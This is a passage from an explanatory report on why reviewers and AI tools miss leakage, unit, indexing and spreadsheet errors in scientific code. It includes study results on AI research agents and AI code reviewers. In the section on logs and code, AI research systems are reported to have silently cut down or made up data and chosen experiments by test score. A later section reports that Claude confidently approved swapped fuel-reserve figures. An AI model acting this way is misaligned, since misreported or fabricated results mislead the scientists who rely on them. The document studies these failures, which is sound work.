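Leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is. It often happens because the analyst prepared the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. *Common pitfalls*, part of the guide to scikit-learn, the Python library behind the glucose script, gives the example of dividing every value by the average. If the average includes the test rows, they have influenced the model. This usually does little harm, because an average over many rows barely depends on any few of them and doesn't involve the answers. Choosing variables by how well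 they predict the answers in the whole dataset can do a great deal of harm.

Leakage also occurs when identical or closely related samples are on both sides of the split, as in the glucose script. The model can then score well by recognising patients from the training data, which doesn't help with new patients.

Sometimes a variable stands in for the answer. Suppose the hospital's file had a column for insulin dose. Doctors prescribe insulin to people with high glucose, so the model's predictions would partly reflect a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Splitting the data correctly into training and test sets doesn't help, because both sets contain the column.

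If an analyst splits a daily time series at random, the model can train on later data than it is tested on, for example by using Monday and Wednesday to predict Tuesday. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a subtler case in a published forecasting project. The code cut one series into overlapping windows and then divided the windows between training and test sets. Two 30-day windows that start a day apart share 29 days, so much of the test data was also in the training set.

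### Predicting coin tosses

The guide to scikit-learn demonstrates leakage with data that contain nothing to discover. In this lightly rewritten version, 200 people each have 10,000 random measurements, and a coin toss decides who counts as ill:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.ensemble import HistGradientBoostingClassifier
from sklearn.feature_selection import SelectKBest
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

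rng = np.random.RandomState(42)
X = rng.standard_normal((200, 10000))   # measurements
y = rng.choice(2, 200)                  # 0 = healthy, 1 = ill
```

The next two steps choose the 25 measurements most strongly related to illness and hold back 50 people as a test set. Only their order differs (`train` and `test` are lists of row numbers):

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| First | `best = SelectKBest(k=25).fit(X, y)` | `train, test = train_test_split(np.arange(200), random_state=42)` |
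| Second | `train, test = train_test_split(np.arange(200), random_state=42)` | `best = SelectKBest(k=25).fit(X[train], y[train])` |
| Accuracy on the test set | 76% | 50% |
| Error rate on the test set | 24% | 50% |

Both versions finish in the same way:

```python
model = HistGradientBoostingClassifier(random_state=1)
model.fit(best.transform(X[train]), y[train])
print(model.score(best.transform(X[test]), y[test]))
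```

The true error rate is 50%, since nobody can predict a coin toss. The wrong version gets 38 of the 50 test people right, which guessing would do about once in 6,500 tries.

With 200 people, a random measurement typically has a correlation of about 0.07 with a random label, in one direction or the other. Among 10,000 such measurements, the 25 with the strongest correlations will exceed about 0.21 by chance. In the wrong version, these chance correlations hold across all 200 people, so what the model learns from 150 of them partly holds for the other 50. In the right version, the chance correlations hold only among the 150 people in the training set.

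Cross-validation doesn't fix this. It divides the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the test set, but if the analyst chose the measurements beforehand, every part has already influenced the choice. When scikit-learn repeats the selection inside each round of cross-validation, the average accuracy is 43%, close to chance. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which selecting variables outside cross-validation produced perfect classification of completely fake data.

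This error is well known. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* course notes present it as the wrong way to cross-validate, with an example that picks 20 genes out of 1,000. Reviewers may still miss it because the same written account can describe both the correct and the flawed analysis. In either case, the analyst could truthfully write that they chose the 25 most informative measurements and tested the model on 50 people who had been held back. The result doesn't raise suspicion either, because 76% is good but believable.

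A reviewer who can run the code can test for leakage by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis. If the accuracy is still consistently well above chance, something is leaking. The test would expose the selection error, but it would miss a variable that stands in for the answer, because shuffling breaks the link between the two. It could also miss repeated samples from the same patient if the reviewer shuffles each row separately, because those samples would no longer share a label.

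### Repeated measurements

Repeated samples cause problems even in analyses that make no predictions. Suppose an AI system only has to estimate the patients' average glucose from the 240 readings, and individual readings have a standard deviation of 2 mmol/L. If the readings were independent, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true average, would be 2/√240, or about 0.13 mmol/L.

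But the readings come from 80 patients, and three readings from one person tend to be similar. Let *n* patients give *m* readings each, with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between two readings from the same patient. The variance of one patient's total is then *m*σ² from the readings themselves, plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² because they vary together. Averaging over all the patients gives:

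standard error = σ/√(*nm*) × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With three readings per patient and a correlation of 0.7, the second factor is √2.4, or about 1.55. The true standard error is therefore 0.20, and the 240 readings give only as much precision as 100 independent ones.

| | Code | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | `df["glucose"].sem()` | 0.13 |
| Right | `df.groupby("patient_id")["glucose"].mean().sem()` | 0.20 |

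The right version averages each patient's readings before calculating the standard error. That is enough here because every patient has three readings.

If the average were 0.3 mmol/L above a reference value, the wrong analysis would give a p-value of 0.02 and the right one 0.13. With these numbers, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate would have a rate of about 21%. Ignoring repeated measurements can also make a standard error too large, for example when the laboratory measures each patient before and after treatment to estimate how much they changed.

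This error is often easier to spot than leakage when a reader has only the written account. A reader who sees 80 patients in one paragraph and a sample size of 240 in the next has enough information to object. Even so, human referees often missed errors of this kind in the *Nature*-family papers.

### Leakage that passed peer review

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have collected studies that found leakage in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest count, from May 2024, is in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. It draws on 41 studies and has reached 648 papers in 30 fields. A few of the studies show how much the results vary:

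| Field | Papers examined | Papers affected | Type of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging | 17 | 17 (100%) | Related samples across the split |
| Law | 171 | 156 (91%) | Stand-in variables, future data, related samples |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 (68%) | Variables selected before the split |
| Genomics | 41 | 23 (56%) | Variables selected before the split |
| Political science | 12 | 4 (33%) | Stand-in variables, future data, preparation before the split |
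| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 (15%) | Related samples across the split |

The total depends on where people have looked. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say the total is probably a vast underestimate, and that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully. Samsonau cites a more recent analysis that found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis.

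These figures show that papers with leakage pass peer review, but they aren't detection rates, because nobody counted the leaky manuscripts that referees stopped. Still, a high detection rate is hard to believe in some fields. Suppose referees in clinical epidemiology had stopped 90% of the affected manuscripts and accepted all the sound ones. The 48 affected and 23 sound papers that were published would then have come from 480 affected manuscripts and 23 sound ones, so 95% of submissions would have been affected. This is a rough argument, because authors can resubmit a rejected manuscript elsewhere.

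Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed the four affected political science papers. All four, published in leading journals, had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a much older method. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset with values already filled in, and one had included stand-ins for the outcome among its predictors. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of the errors by reading the papers.

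Leakage is a conceptual flaw, but an expert who judges only the argument may have no way to see it. These cases therefore count against the view that experts catch conceptual flaws and miss coding errors. The third view explains them better, because the evidence was in the code and data.

Hidden code can't be the whole explanation. In 14 of the 41 studies, the problems included having no separate test set, which a referee could often notice from the paper. Some referees may not have known that a test set was necessary, or may have accepted its absence because it was normal in their field. Lack of time is another likely reason. In a news story reprinted by Machine Learning Times, Kapoor said that peer reviewers don't have time to scrutinise these models.

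Leakage can also go unnoticed long after publication. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet", which asks for precise arguments that no leakage has occurred. They say it would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers, but they already knew what the errors were when they made that claim. An AI system could fill in the sheet in seconds, but a reviewer would still have to check the answers against the code.

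### An AI-written paper that passed review

Nearly all of those papers were written by people. In a 2025 experiment, the Japanese company Sakana AI and university collaborators submitted three papers produced from start to finish by their AI system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The system chose hypotheses, wrote and ran the code, and wrote up the results. The organisers had agreed to the submissions. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

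One of them, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so getting in was fairly easy.

The paper reported a failed attempt to improve how neural networks handle unfamiliar arithmetic. The AI trained the networks on 1,000 expressions such as "3+4" and tested them on 200 that were supposedly "not seen during training". The system's developers inspected the code and found that it drew both sets at random from the same small pool, without removing repeats. They generated the data ten times using addition and multiplication, and reported that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

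The true overlap was probably much larger. The code combines two digits from 1 to 9 using one of two operators, so there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. After 1,000 random draws, the chance that a given expression has never come up is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so more than 99% of the test questions should have appeared in training. The developers don't explain how they counted, but 200 test questions drawn from this pool would contain about 115 different expressions, and 115 out of 200 is about 57%, close to their figure. They may have counted repeated test questions only once but still divided by 200. If so, they underestimated the leakage even after finding it in the code.

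The paper reported that the method had failed, so leakage didn't produce a false success here. But if the test contained almost no unfamiliar expressions, the experiment could hardly show whether the method helped with them.

The code also differed from the paper in what it penalised. The paper described a penalty on changes in the network's hidden state, which carries information from one symbol to the next. The code penalised changes in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol when it enters the network. One of the two public reviews repeated the paper's incorrect description when summarising the method. The reviewers asked for a clearer rationale, other types of network and more realistic tasks, but neither public review mentioned the code.

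The reviewers discussed the argument and overlooked the code, which looks like what the second view predicts. But they also seem to have missed a contradiction in the paper itself. The text described two networks as performing about equally well, while a figure showed one reaching 100% accuracy and clearly beating the other. One reviewer gave a confidence score of 2 and might not have understood central parts of the paper.

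Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that they also looked at the code before submission, choosing the three papers partly by whether it correctly implemented the idea. Either this check missed the embeddings problem or the team didn't consider it serious enough to exclude the paper. Sakana AI also had the system repeat its experiments several times to make the results more reliable, but this doesn't expose leakage, because every run draws its test questions from the same pool.

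### What logs and code add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined The AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task in which a model had to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. To detect improper use of test data, they reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest leakage.

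A review of 40 runs found no case where a system had trained on the test data. In seven runs, however, a system used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and the resulting papers didn't always disclose this. In three of those seven, the reported accuracy was 100%, which would look excellent to a reader who didn't know the data had been cut down or made up.

Both systems also let test results influence which experiments they pursued or reported. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0% before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

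Choosing the model that scores best on the test set does more harm when the test set is small. If an analyst tests five useless yes-or-no models on 50 people, the best will score about 58% on average. With 10,000 people, it will score about 50.6%. If the paper omits the discarded runs, a reader can't tell how many there were.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such problems. No people took part. For each of four types of problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Few projects had leakage naturally, so the researchers planted it by putting test data into the training set and changing the logs to match. Gemini received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

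| Problem | Found from the paper alone | False alarms | Found with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |

When given only the paper, the model reported leakage more often in sound projects than in leaky ones. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and logs but don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no sign of the planted leakage, and no reviewer could have done better than chance by reading them alone. Natural leakage might leave more clues in a paper, such as a suspiciously high score.

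The improvement with logs and code is large, but the model had an easier job than most reviewers. Its instructions named the problem and explained how to recognise it. Half the projects contained that problem, which is probably a much higher share than in real work. If ten of every 100 analyses had leakage, the same model would flag about eight of them along with 20 sound ones, and someone would have to check which of the flagged analyses had leakage.

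People may benefit less, because they have to find time to read the extra material. The reviewers in Queen and colleagues' study had the code but found almost none of the planted misstatements.

### Searching scientific code automatically

The forecasting project with overlapping windows came from a search of published research code with scicode-lint, a tool Samsonau released in March 2026. It asks a small language model 66 questions about each file, such as whether the code calculates scaling statistics before splitting the data. Samsonau ran it on code from 38 papers that applied machine learning to science, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the tool's findings were correct.

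Of the 32 papers with suitable files, 24 had at least one finding that the judge accepted. An accepted finding doesn't necessarily mean a paper's results were wrong, because many of the tool's questions concern slow code or programs that fail on a different computer. Only 21 of the 137 findings were in the most serious category, which includes leakage, and the judge accepted five of those. The search can't measure how many errors the tool missed.

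In a separate test, people had already labelled the leakage in notebooks, which are files that combine code with its output. The tool found every case of leakage during data preparation, although about a third of its warnings were false. It found 18% of the cases where an analyst had used the same test data repeatedly, and none of the cases where training and test samples overlapped.

This fits the third view, since preparing data before the split is often recognisable from a few lines, while overlap may depend on how the samples are related. But the evidence comes from one small model, and people may not find the same cases difficult. The tool also reads only one file at a time, so it could miss leakage spread across two files.

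## Indexing, unit and data-handling errors under review

Reviewers can notice a mechanical error, such as a dropped row or a forgotten unit conversion, only if the faulty line looks wrong in the code or its effect looks wrong in the results. Many mechanical errors look wrong in neither place. They may have a reputation for being easy to catch because anyone can understand them once they are pointed out, whereas reviewers need some training to recognise leakage or an unsuitable model.

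### Looking wrong in the code or in the result

Suppose a reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a faulty line of code and a 90% chance of noticing the strange result it produces. If the two are independent, the chance of missing both is 0.6 × 0.1, so the reviewer catches the error 94% of the time. If the result looks normal and the second chance is only 5%, the reviewer catches the error 43% of the time, or 5% of the time without reading the code.

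Consider a trial in which 10,000 patients with a fever receive either 500 mg of a drug or a placebo, with 5,000 in each group. The drug lowers temperature by 0.5 °C more than the placebo does. One file records how much each patient's temperature changed, and a second lists their treatment groups in the same order. An AI system combines them:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("temperatures.csv")
df["group"] = pd.read_csv("groups.csv", header=0, names=["group"])["group"]
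print(df.groupby("group")["change"].mean())
```

The setting `header=0` makes pandas treat the first line of `groups.csv` as a heading. If the file has no heading, pandas drops the first patient's label, so each patient gets the next patient's label and the last patient gets none. The code then skips the last patient without a warning. The correct setting is `header=None`, but a reviewer can't know that without opening the file.

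The damage depends on how the file is sorted. If the patients are in random order, their labels have nothing to do with their treatment, and the drug's effect disappears from the results. If the hospital alternated between drug and placebo, everyone gets the opposite label, and the drug seems to make fevers worse. If the file lists all the drug patients first, only one person gets the wrong label and the result barely changes. In all three cases, the group sizes are 5,000 and 4,999, and the average temperature change across all patients is correct.

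Other slips in the same trial would look very different to someone reading the results:

| Error | Correct figure | Reported figure | What a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milligrams read as grams | 500 mg dose | 500 g dose | Nobody takes half a kilogram of a drug |
| Changes in °F labelled as °C | 0.5 °C drop | 0.9 °C drop | Probably nothing, since both are plausible |
| One row dropped | 0.5 °C drop | Differs by less than 0.001 °C | Nothing, even if that patient was 4 °C from the average |
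| Labels shifted, random order | 0.5 °C drop | No effect | A drug that doesn't work, which is common |
| Labels shifted, alternating order | 0.5 °C drop | 0.5 °C rise | A surprising result that may have an explanation |

The Fahrenheit error multiplies the effect by 1.8. It is hard to notice because the analysis reports only changes in temperature, not actual readings such as a body temperature of 101 °C, which a reader would question at once. The dropped row is also hard to notice, but missing it does almost no harm. A detection rate that gives the dropped row and the shifted labels equal weight is a poor measure of how much harm gets past review.

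Barowy, Gochev and Berger (2014), in *CheckCell*, used software instead of people to compare the two ways of noticing an error. They had 946 online workers retype strings of text and numbers, used the mistakes to build a generator of realistic typing errors, and put such errors into real spreadsheets. A standard outlier test looked for odd-looking inputs, while their own tool, CheckCell, looked for inputs with an unusual effect on the spreadsheet's results. In 2,836 trials with numerical errors, the outlier test found 448 errors and CheckCell found 344, including 205 found by both, and the two together missed 79%.

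Most of the typing errors hardly changed the results, so many of those misses were harmless. The errors that only CheckCell found tended to be serious even though the inputs looked ordinary. In one illustration, someone types an exam mark of 87 as 78, which is a normal mark but changes the student's final result from a pass to a fail.

### Errors in files that readers did not have

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, but grew by about 3% when debt was somewhat lower. Politicians in the United States and Europe used the finding to argue for austerity. The paper appeared in a proceedings issue without peer review, so no referee had a chance to catch the error in its spreadsheet. Other economists missed the error for three years, but they didn't have the working file.

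Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that they could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the public data and asked for the spreadsheet. It arrived on 4 April 2013, and they posted their criticism on 15 April. The formulas averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) acknowledged the mistake in *Errata* and thanked Herndon, Ash and Pollin for finding it.

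An incomplete range is a fairly ordinary spreadsheet error, and about half of the experienced users in Anderson's experiment caught one. It was also a small part of what Herndon and colleagues objected to. They recalculated average growth above the 90% threshold with different combinations of the problems:

| Problems included | Average growth |
|---|---|
| None, with every year in every country counting equally | 2.2% |
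| Incomplete range only | 1.9% |
| Missing years for three countries only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a miscopied figure for New Zealand | −0.1% |

Most of the error came from the way the missing years and the weights combined. New Zealand had five years of high debt, but the spreadsheet used only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That single year then counted as much as 19 years of British data. Reinhart and Rogoff agreed that the incomplete range changed the average by 0.3 points, but they did not accept the criticism of their weights. Herndon and colleagues describe the missing New Zealand years as a deliberate exclusion, but the errata list two of them as a coding correction.

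When Barowy and colleagues ran CheckCell on the spreadsheet, it flagged Norway's growth of 10.2% in 1946, the country's only year in its debt category. That figure's large influence was another symptom of the weighting problem. A check for influential values can find a number that counts for too much, but it can't find the five omitted countries because their data never entered the calculation.

Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, and his group published five peer-reviewed papers between 2001 and 2005, three of them in *Science*. The papers described the structures of two bacterial transporter proteins. Crystallographers work out a structure from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. Many of the measurements come in pairs, and small differences within each pair help to distinguish a structure from its mirror image. An in-house program had swapped the two members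 of every pair, so the group calculated a mirror-image map of the protein, tried to fit a normal protein into it, and put essentially every atom in the wrong place.

Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, made the same swap in data from two other proteins. The usual quality statistics were almost identical to the correct ones. A crystallographer would probably have noticed in a sharp map that the protein's helices twisted the wrong way, but the first paper's map was too blurred to show this clearly.

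The structures fitted the data held back for testing rather badly, which was a warning sign. The group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of one structure at once, which improved the score. They had also chosen the test data at random from crystals containing several related copies of the protein, so the test data weren't fully independent of the data used for fitting. The repeated samples in the glucose script cause much the same problem.

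Some experts had doubts from the start. In Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Christopher Higgins, who studied these transporters, says "we looked at [the structure] and knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (Korkhov and Tate, 2009) notes that Chang's structures of the other protein were completely different from an earlier one obtained by electron microscopy. A blog post, *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007), quotes a *Science* news story in which another researcher, David Clarke, said journals had been reluctant to accept biochemical results that contradicted Chang's. Specialists noticed the strange result, as the second view would predict, but their suspicion was not enough to overturn a published structure.

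The evidence came in 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a higher-resolution structure of a related protein. Chang's group then traced the problem to the program and retracted all five papers. The crystallographer Terwilliger argued on a mailing list that others could have discovered the error if the group had deposited the paired measurements. Similar errors still get into public archives. *Validation of helical symmetry parameters in EMDB* reports entries with two values swapped, but the most common error it found was a wrong sign for the direction of a helix's twist.

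### Errors on the page

Reviewers have missed other mechanical errors in files and papers that anyone could open. For example, Excel turns the gene name SEPT2 into the date 2-Sep and MARCH1 into 1-Mar. Researchers first described the problem in 2004, according to *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016).

In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) used a script to search the supplementary files of genomics papers from 2014 to 2020, then opened every suspicious file to confirm the errors. Of 11,117 papers with gene lists in Excel, 3,436 (30.9%) contained damaged names. The rate didn't fall after the 2016 paper drew attention to the problem. It was 44% in *Nature*, perhaps because its papers have more and longer lists. In June 2022, *Gene Updater* still found date errors in 28 of 81 gene files from a group of journals.

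A reviewer can see that a date doesn't belong in a list of genes without knowing any biology, but the list may have thousands of rows and be in a supplementary file that referees have little time to check. Sorting the column takes a few seconds and brings the dates to the top. In about 16% of a sample of affected files, the dates had turned into five-digit numbers, because Excel stores dates as numbers (2 September 2016 is 42615). Sorting exposes these too.

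Python doesn't convert gene names this way, so an AI system that analyses the data in Python won't normally introduce the error. But it may receive a spreadsheet that already contains converted names. If it then matches genes between two tables, the genes with converted names can drop out without an error message.

Inconsistent p-values are visible in the main text. Suppose a psychology paper reports "t(28) = 2.0, p = .03" for a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Any t-value that rounds to 2.0 would give a p-value between .0498 and .0613, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

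A program called statcheck does this calculation automatically. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on 258,105 results from 16,695 articles in eight journals. Half the articles contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an inconsistency that changed whether a result was statistically significant. These errors were more common among results reported as significant. Researchers may be quicker to recheck a disappointing result than a welcome one, but the data can't establish the cause.

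The program makes some mistakes. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, it could read only about two thirds of the results, and it flagged 7.2% of those as inconsistent, compared with 4.3% in the manual check. Much of the difference arose because it counts "p = .000" as an error, and some because it flagged p-values that researchers had properly adjusted for running many tests. It is still accurate enough to be useful. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* reports that two psychology journals use it in peer review.

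These figures, like the counts of papers with leakage, aren't detection rates, but they are a problem for the third view, that visibility depends on how many lines a reviewer has to compare. On that view, a date among gene names and a wrong p-value should be some of the easiest errors to find, since each needs only one line. But a reviewer has to reach the right row to see the date, and few people can work out a p-value in their heads.

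### Working out units from code

No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers detect unit errors in analysis code. The closest experiment asked people to name the right unit, a skill they would need to spot a wrong one. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (2018) showed 71 programmers code snippets from robotics projects, averaging 18 lines. For each snippet, the programmers chose the unit of a highlighted variable from 21 options, including "no units" and "other". Some questions came with a suggested answer and a note that it might be wrong.

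| Suggestion | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 71 of 138 (51%) |
| Correct unit | 103 of 142 (73%) |
| Wrong unit | 39 of 137 (28%) |

People who answered correctly without a suggestion took more than two minutes on average. A later version of the study, *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, had 97 participants and also found 51% accuracy. Showing three suggestions instead of one kept the benefit of a correct suggestion without the harm of a wrong one.

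Clues in the surrounding code mattered more than the complexity of the unit. Everyone who saw one variable without a suggestion identified its unit correctly, probably because its value came from a function whose name gave the answer. Only two of 12 answers were right for two variables measured in radians, a simple unit for angles. More experienced programmers did not do reliably better.

A comment in AI-written code can act like one of these suggestions. In the glucose script, the comment gives mg/dL for values that are in mmol/L. The wrong suggestions in the experiment were random, often absurd units, and they came with a warning. An AI's wrong comment is likely to be more believable, so it might mislead people more. Reviewers who know the field may be misled less than the participants, three quarters of whom had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems. For example,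 a doctor who sees glucose values of about 5 may recognise the unit immediately.

Software can catch some unit errors. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) describes CamFort, a tool that picks a small set of variables for the programmer to label with units, then works out the units of the rest. A similar tool in *Precise inference of expressive units of measurement types* checked 234,000 lines from eight scientific computing projects and found unit errors that a standard units library had missed. These tools check whether a program's units are consistent with each other. If someone labels the glucose column as mg/dL when the file is in mmol/L, the program can pass the check and the answer will still be wrong by a factor of 18.

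### Boundary errors and specialist conventions

Off-by-one errors usually need no outside information, but people missed about half of the wrong boundaries in the code review experiments described earlier.

AI reviewers may do much better on familiar errors of this sort. Zietsman (2026) planted one textbook bug in each of five short Python functions, including an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages and a wrong leap-year rule. Anthropic's Claude reviewed each function five times and found the bug every time. People didn't review the same functions, so these results can't be compared directly with the human figures.

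Claude's results were less consistent when the code broke a field's convention. It found three of five such bugs in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known points. The code was tidy and the arithmetic worked, so only someone who knew the bond-market convention could tell it was wrong. In a first attempt at this experiment, comments in the code stated the correct conventions. Zietsman removed the comments because the model could compare the code with them.

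A third test used five more specialist bugs and four AI reviewers, two of them based on Anthropic models. All four found an error in electricity billing every time, and none found a violation of a rule for coding medical diagnoses. In all five runs, one reviewer, Amazon Q, found a mistake about when the gas industry's day begins, but it found the mistake in only two runs after Zietsman deleted an unused line that hinted at the problem.

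These were tiny experiments with planted bugs, which Zietsman chose to test the idea that AI reviewers miss unfamiliar conventions. Newer models may recognize more of them. Still, the results don't divide neatly into mechanical and conceptual errors. One bug in the third test simply swapped two fuel reserves, giving jets the 45 minutes meant for piston aircraft and piston aircraft the 30 minutes meant for jets. Google's Gemini caught it in every run. Claude approved the code all five times, each time stating the swapped figures as the official rule.

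## Whether clean, confident AI code hides errors

Claude's approval of the swapped fuel reserves contained no hint of doubt, so a busy reader would have found it hard to question. Similarly, a common worry about AI-written code is that it looks so tidy, and the AI sounds so sure of it, that people stop looking for errors.

The worry that clean, confident AI code hides errors combines four things that could each affect a reviewer separately. The code may be readable, with descriptive names and a clear layout. The AI may explain it confidently, in comments or a write-up. The result may be the one the scientist hoped for. And the reviewer may know that an AI wrote the code, for example from a provenance label, which says whether an AI or a person wrote it.

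In the glucose script, the variable names are fairly clear, the comment about mg/dL is confidently worded but wrong, and leakage makes R² pleasingly high. These features can occur separately. A scientist could get the same high R² from a colleague's ugly, uncommented script.

### The case that polish hides errors

The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that errors in AI-generated code are hard for reviewers to spot. Human programmers go wrong in many ways, such as slips, overconfidence and misread specifications, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often see the mistake. A language model builds its code from likely sequences of text, so the code tends to look plausible whether or not it is correct.

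Spinellis also thinks reviewers are bad at judging how well they understand what they read. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it, or the change probably won't work, but a reviewer can approve an AI's change that has passed the automated tests without understanding it, and may never find out that they didn't. People overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as can openers and sewing machines, and code that is easy to read could create the same illusion.

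Tidiness could also remove a useful warning. A tired or confused programmer may write clumsy code and introduce a bug in the same place, so it makes sense for a reviewer to check the clumsy parts first. Suppose a script has ten blocks, one of them faulty, and a reviewer has time to read three carefully. If all ten look equally tidy, the reviewer has a 30% chance of reading the faulty one. If instead the faulty block has a 60% chance of looking untidy and each sound block has a 20% chance, a reviewer who starts with the untidy blocks will read the faulty one about 61% of the time. These percentages are invented to illustrate how uniformly tidy code could make errors harder to find, even if every line is easier to read.

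Reviewers don't always treat odd code as a warning, though. In an interview for *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), a game developer assumed that a person who wrote something strangely complex probably had a reason, because "they went through the effort of writing this". The same oddness seemed suspicious to the developer in an AI's code.

Spinellis explains why people might miss more errors in AI-written code, but offers no measurements showing that they do.

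### What readable names do

The opposing argument is that clear code exposes errors, because a descriptive name records what the code is supposed to do. An AI system might split the glucose data with this function:

```python
def split_by_patient(samples):
    """Keep each patient's samples on the same side of the split."""
    return train_test_split(samples, test_size=0.25, random_state=0)
```

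The last line shuffles individual rows, so what the function does doesn't match its name. Someone who reads all three lines will probably notice, because the correct plan is right above the code that breaks it. An untidy version might be just `a, b = train_test_split(d, test_size=0.25, random_state=0)`, and the reviewer would have to think of the repeated samples unprompted.

However, the main part of the analysis would contain only the call, `train, test = split_by_patient(samples)`. The function's name can help a careful reader find the error, but a reviewer who reads only that line will probably feel more reassured than if the function were named `f`, and may miss the error as a result.

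Experiments on names mostly involve careful readers, and their results favour clear names. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, asked 88 Java developers to find defects in 27-line snippets. One snippet was meant to turn names like `text_in_notation` into `textInNotation`, but it lowercased the first letter of each later word instead of capitalising it. In one version, a function named `camelcase` called `lowercase`. The contradiction is easier to see in the other version, where `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase` called `lowercaseFirstLetter`.

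Developers found defects that required understanding the code about 14% faster with the longer names, though only the more experienced developers clearly benefited. The names made no difference to how quickly they found syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without understanding the code. Schankin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues, in which people found errors faster when names were full words rather than single letters or abbreviations, but again only when they had to understand the code in depth.

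Both experiments measured speed. The 88 developers knew that each snippet contained a defect, and the analysis left out anyone who failed to find one after three attempts. Reviewers of an AI's analysis don't know whether it contains an error, and the question here is about the reviewers who never find it.

Variable names help only if they are accurate. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six short functions from popular Java libraries. Some saw the original names, while others started with single letters instead. For three of the six functions, the original names gave no significant advantage, which is striking because people had chosen them for these libraries. Avidan and Feitelson attribute this to poor and even misleading names, but with only nine developers, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence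 by itself. The developers were also trying to work out what correct code did, so the experiment doesn't show whether bad names make people miss bugs.

AI-written code can have bad names too. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. The code's faults included names that indicate incorrect algorithms. If a function named `linear_interpolation` does use linear interpolation but the task needs another method, a reviewer who knows the right method can spot the error from the name. If the function does something else, the name hides what the code does. The summary doesn't separate these cases, and Codex is far behind current models.

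### Layout and complexity

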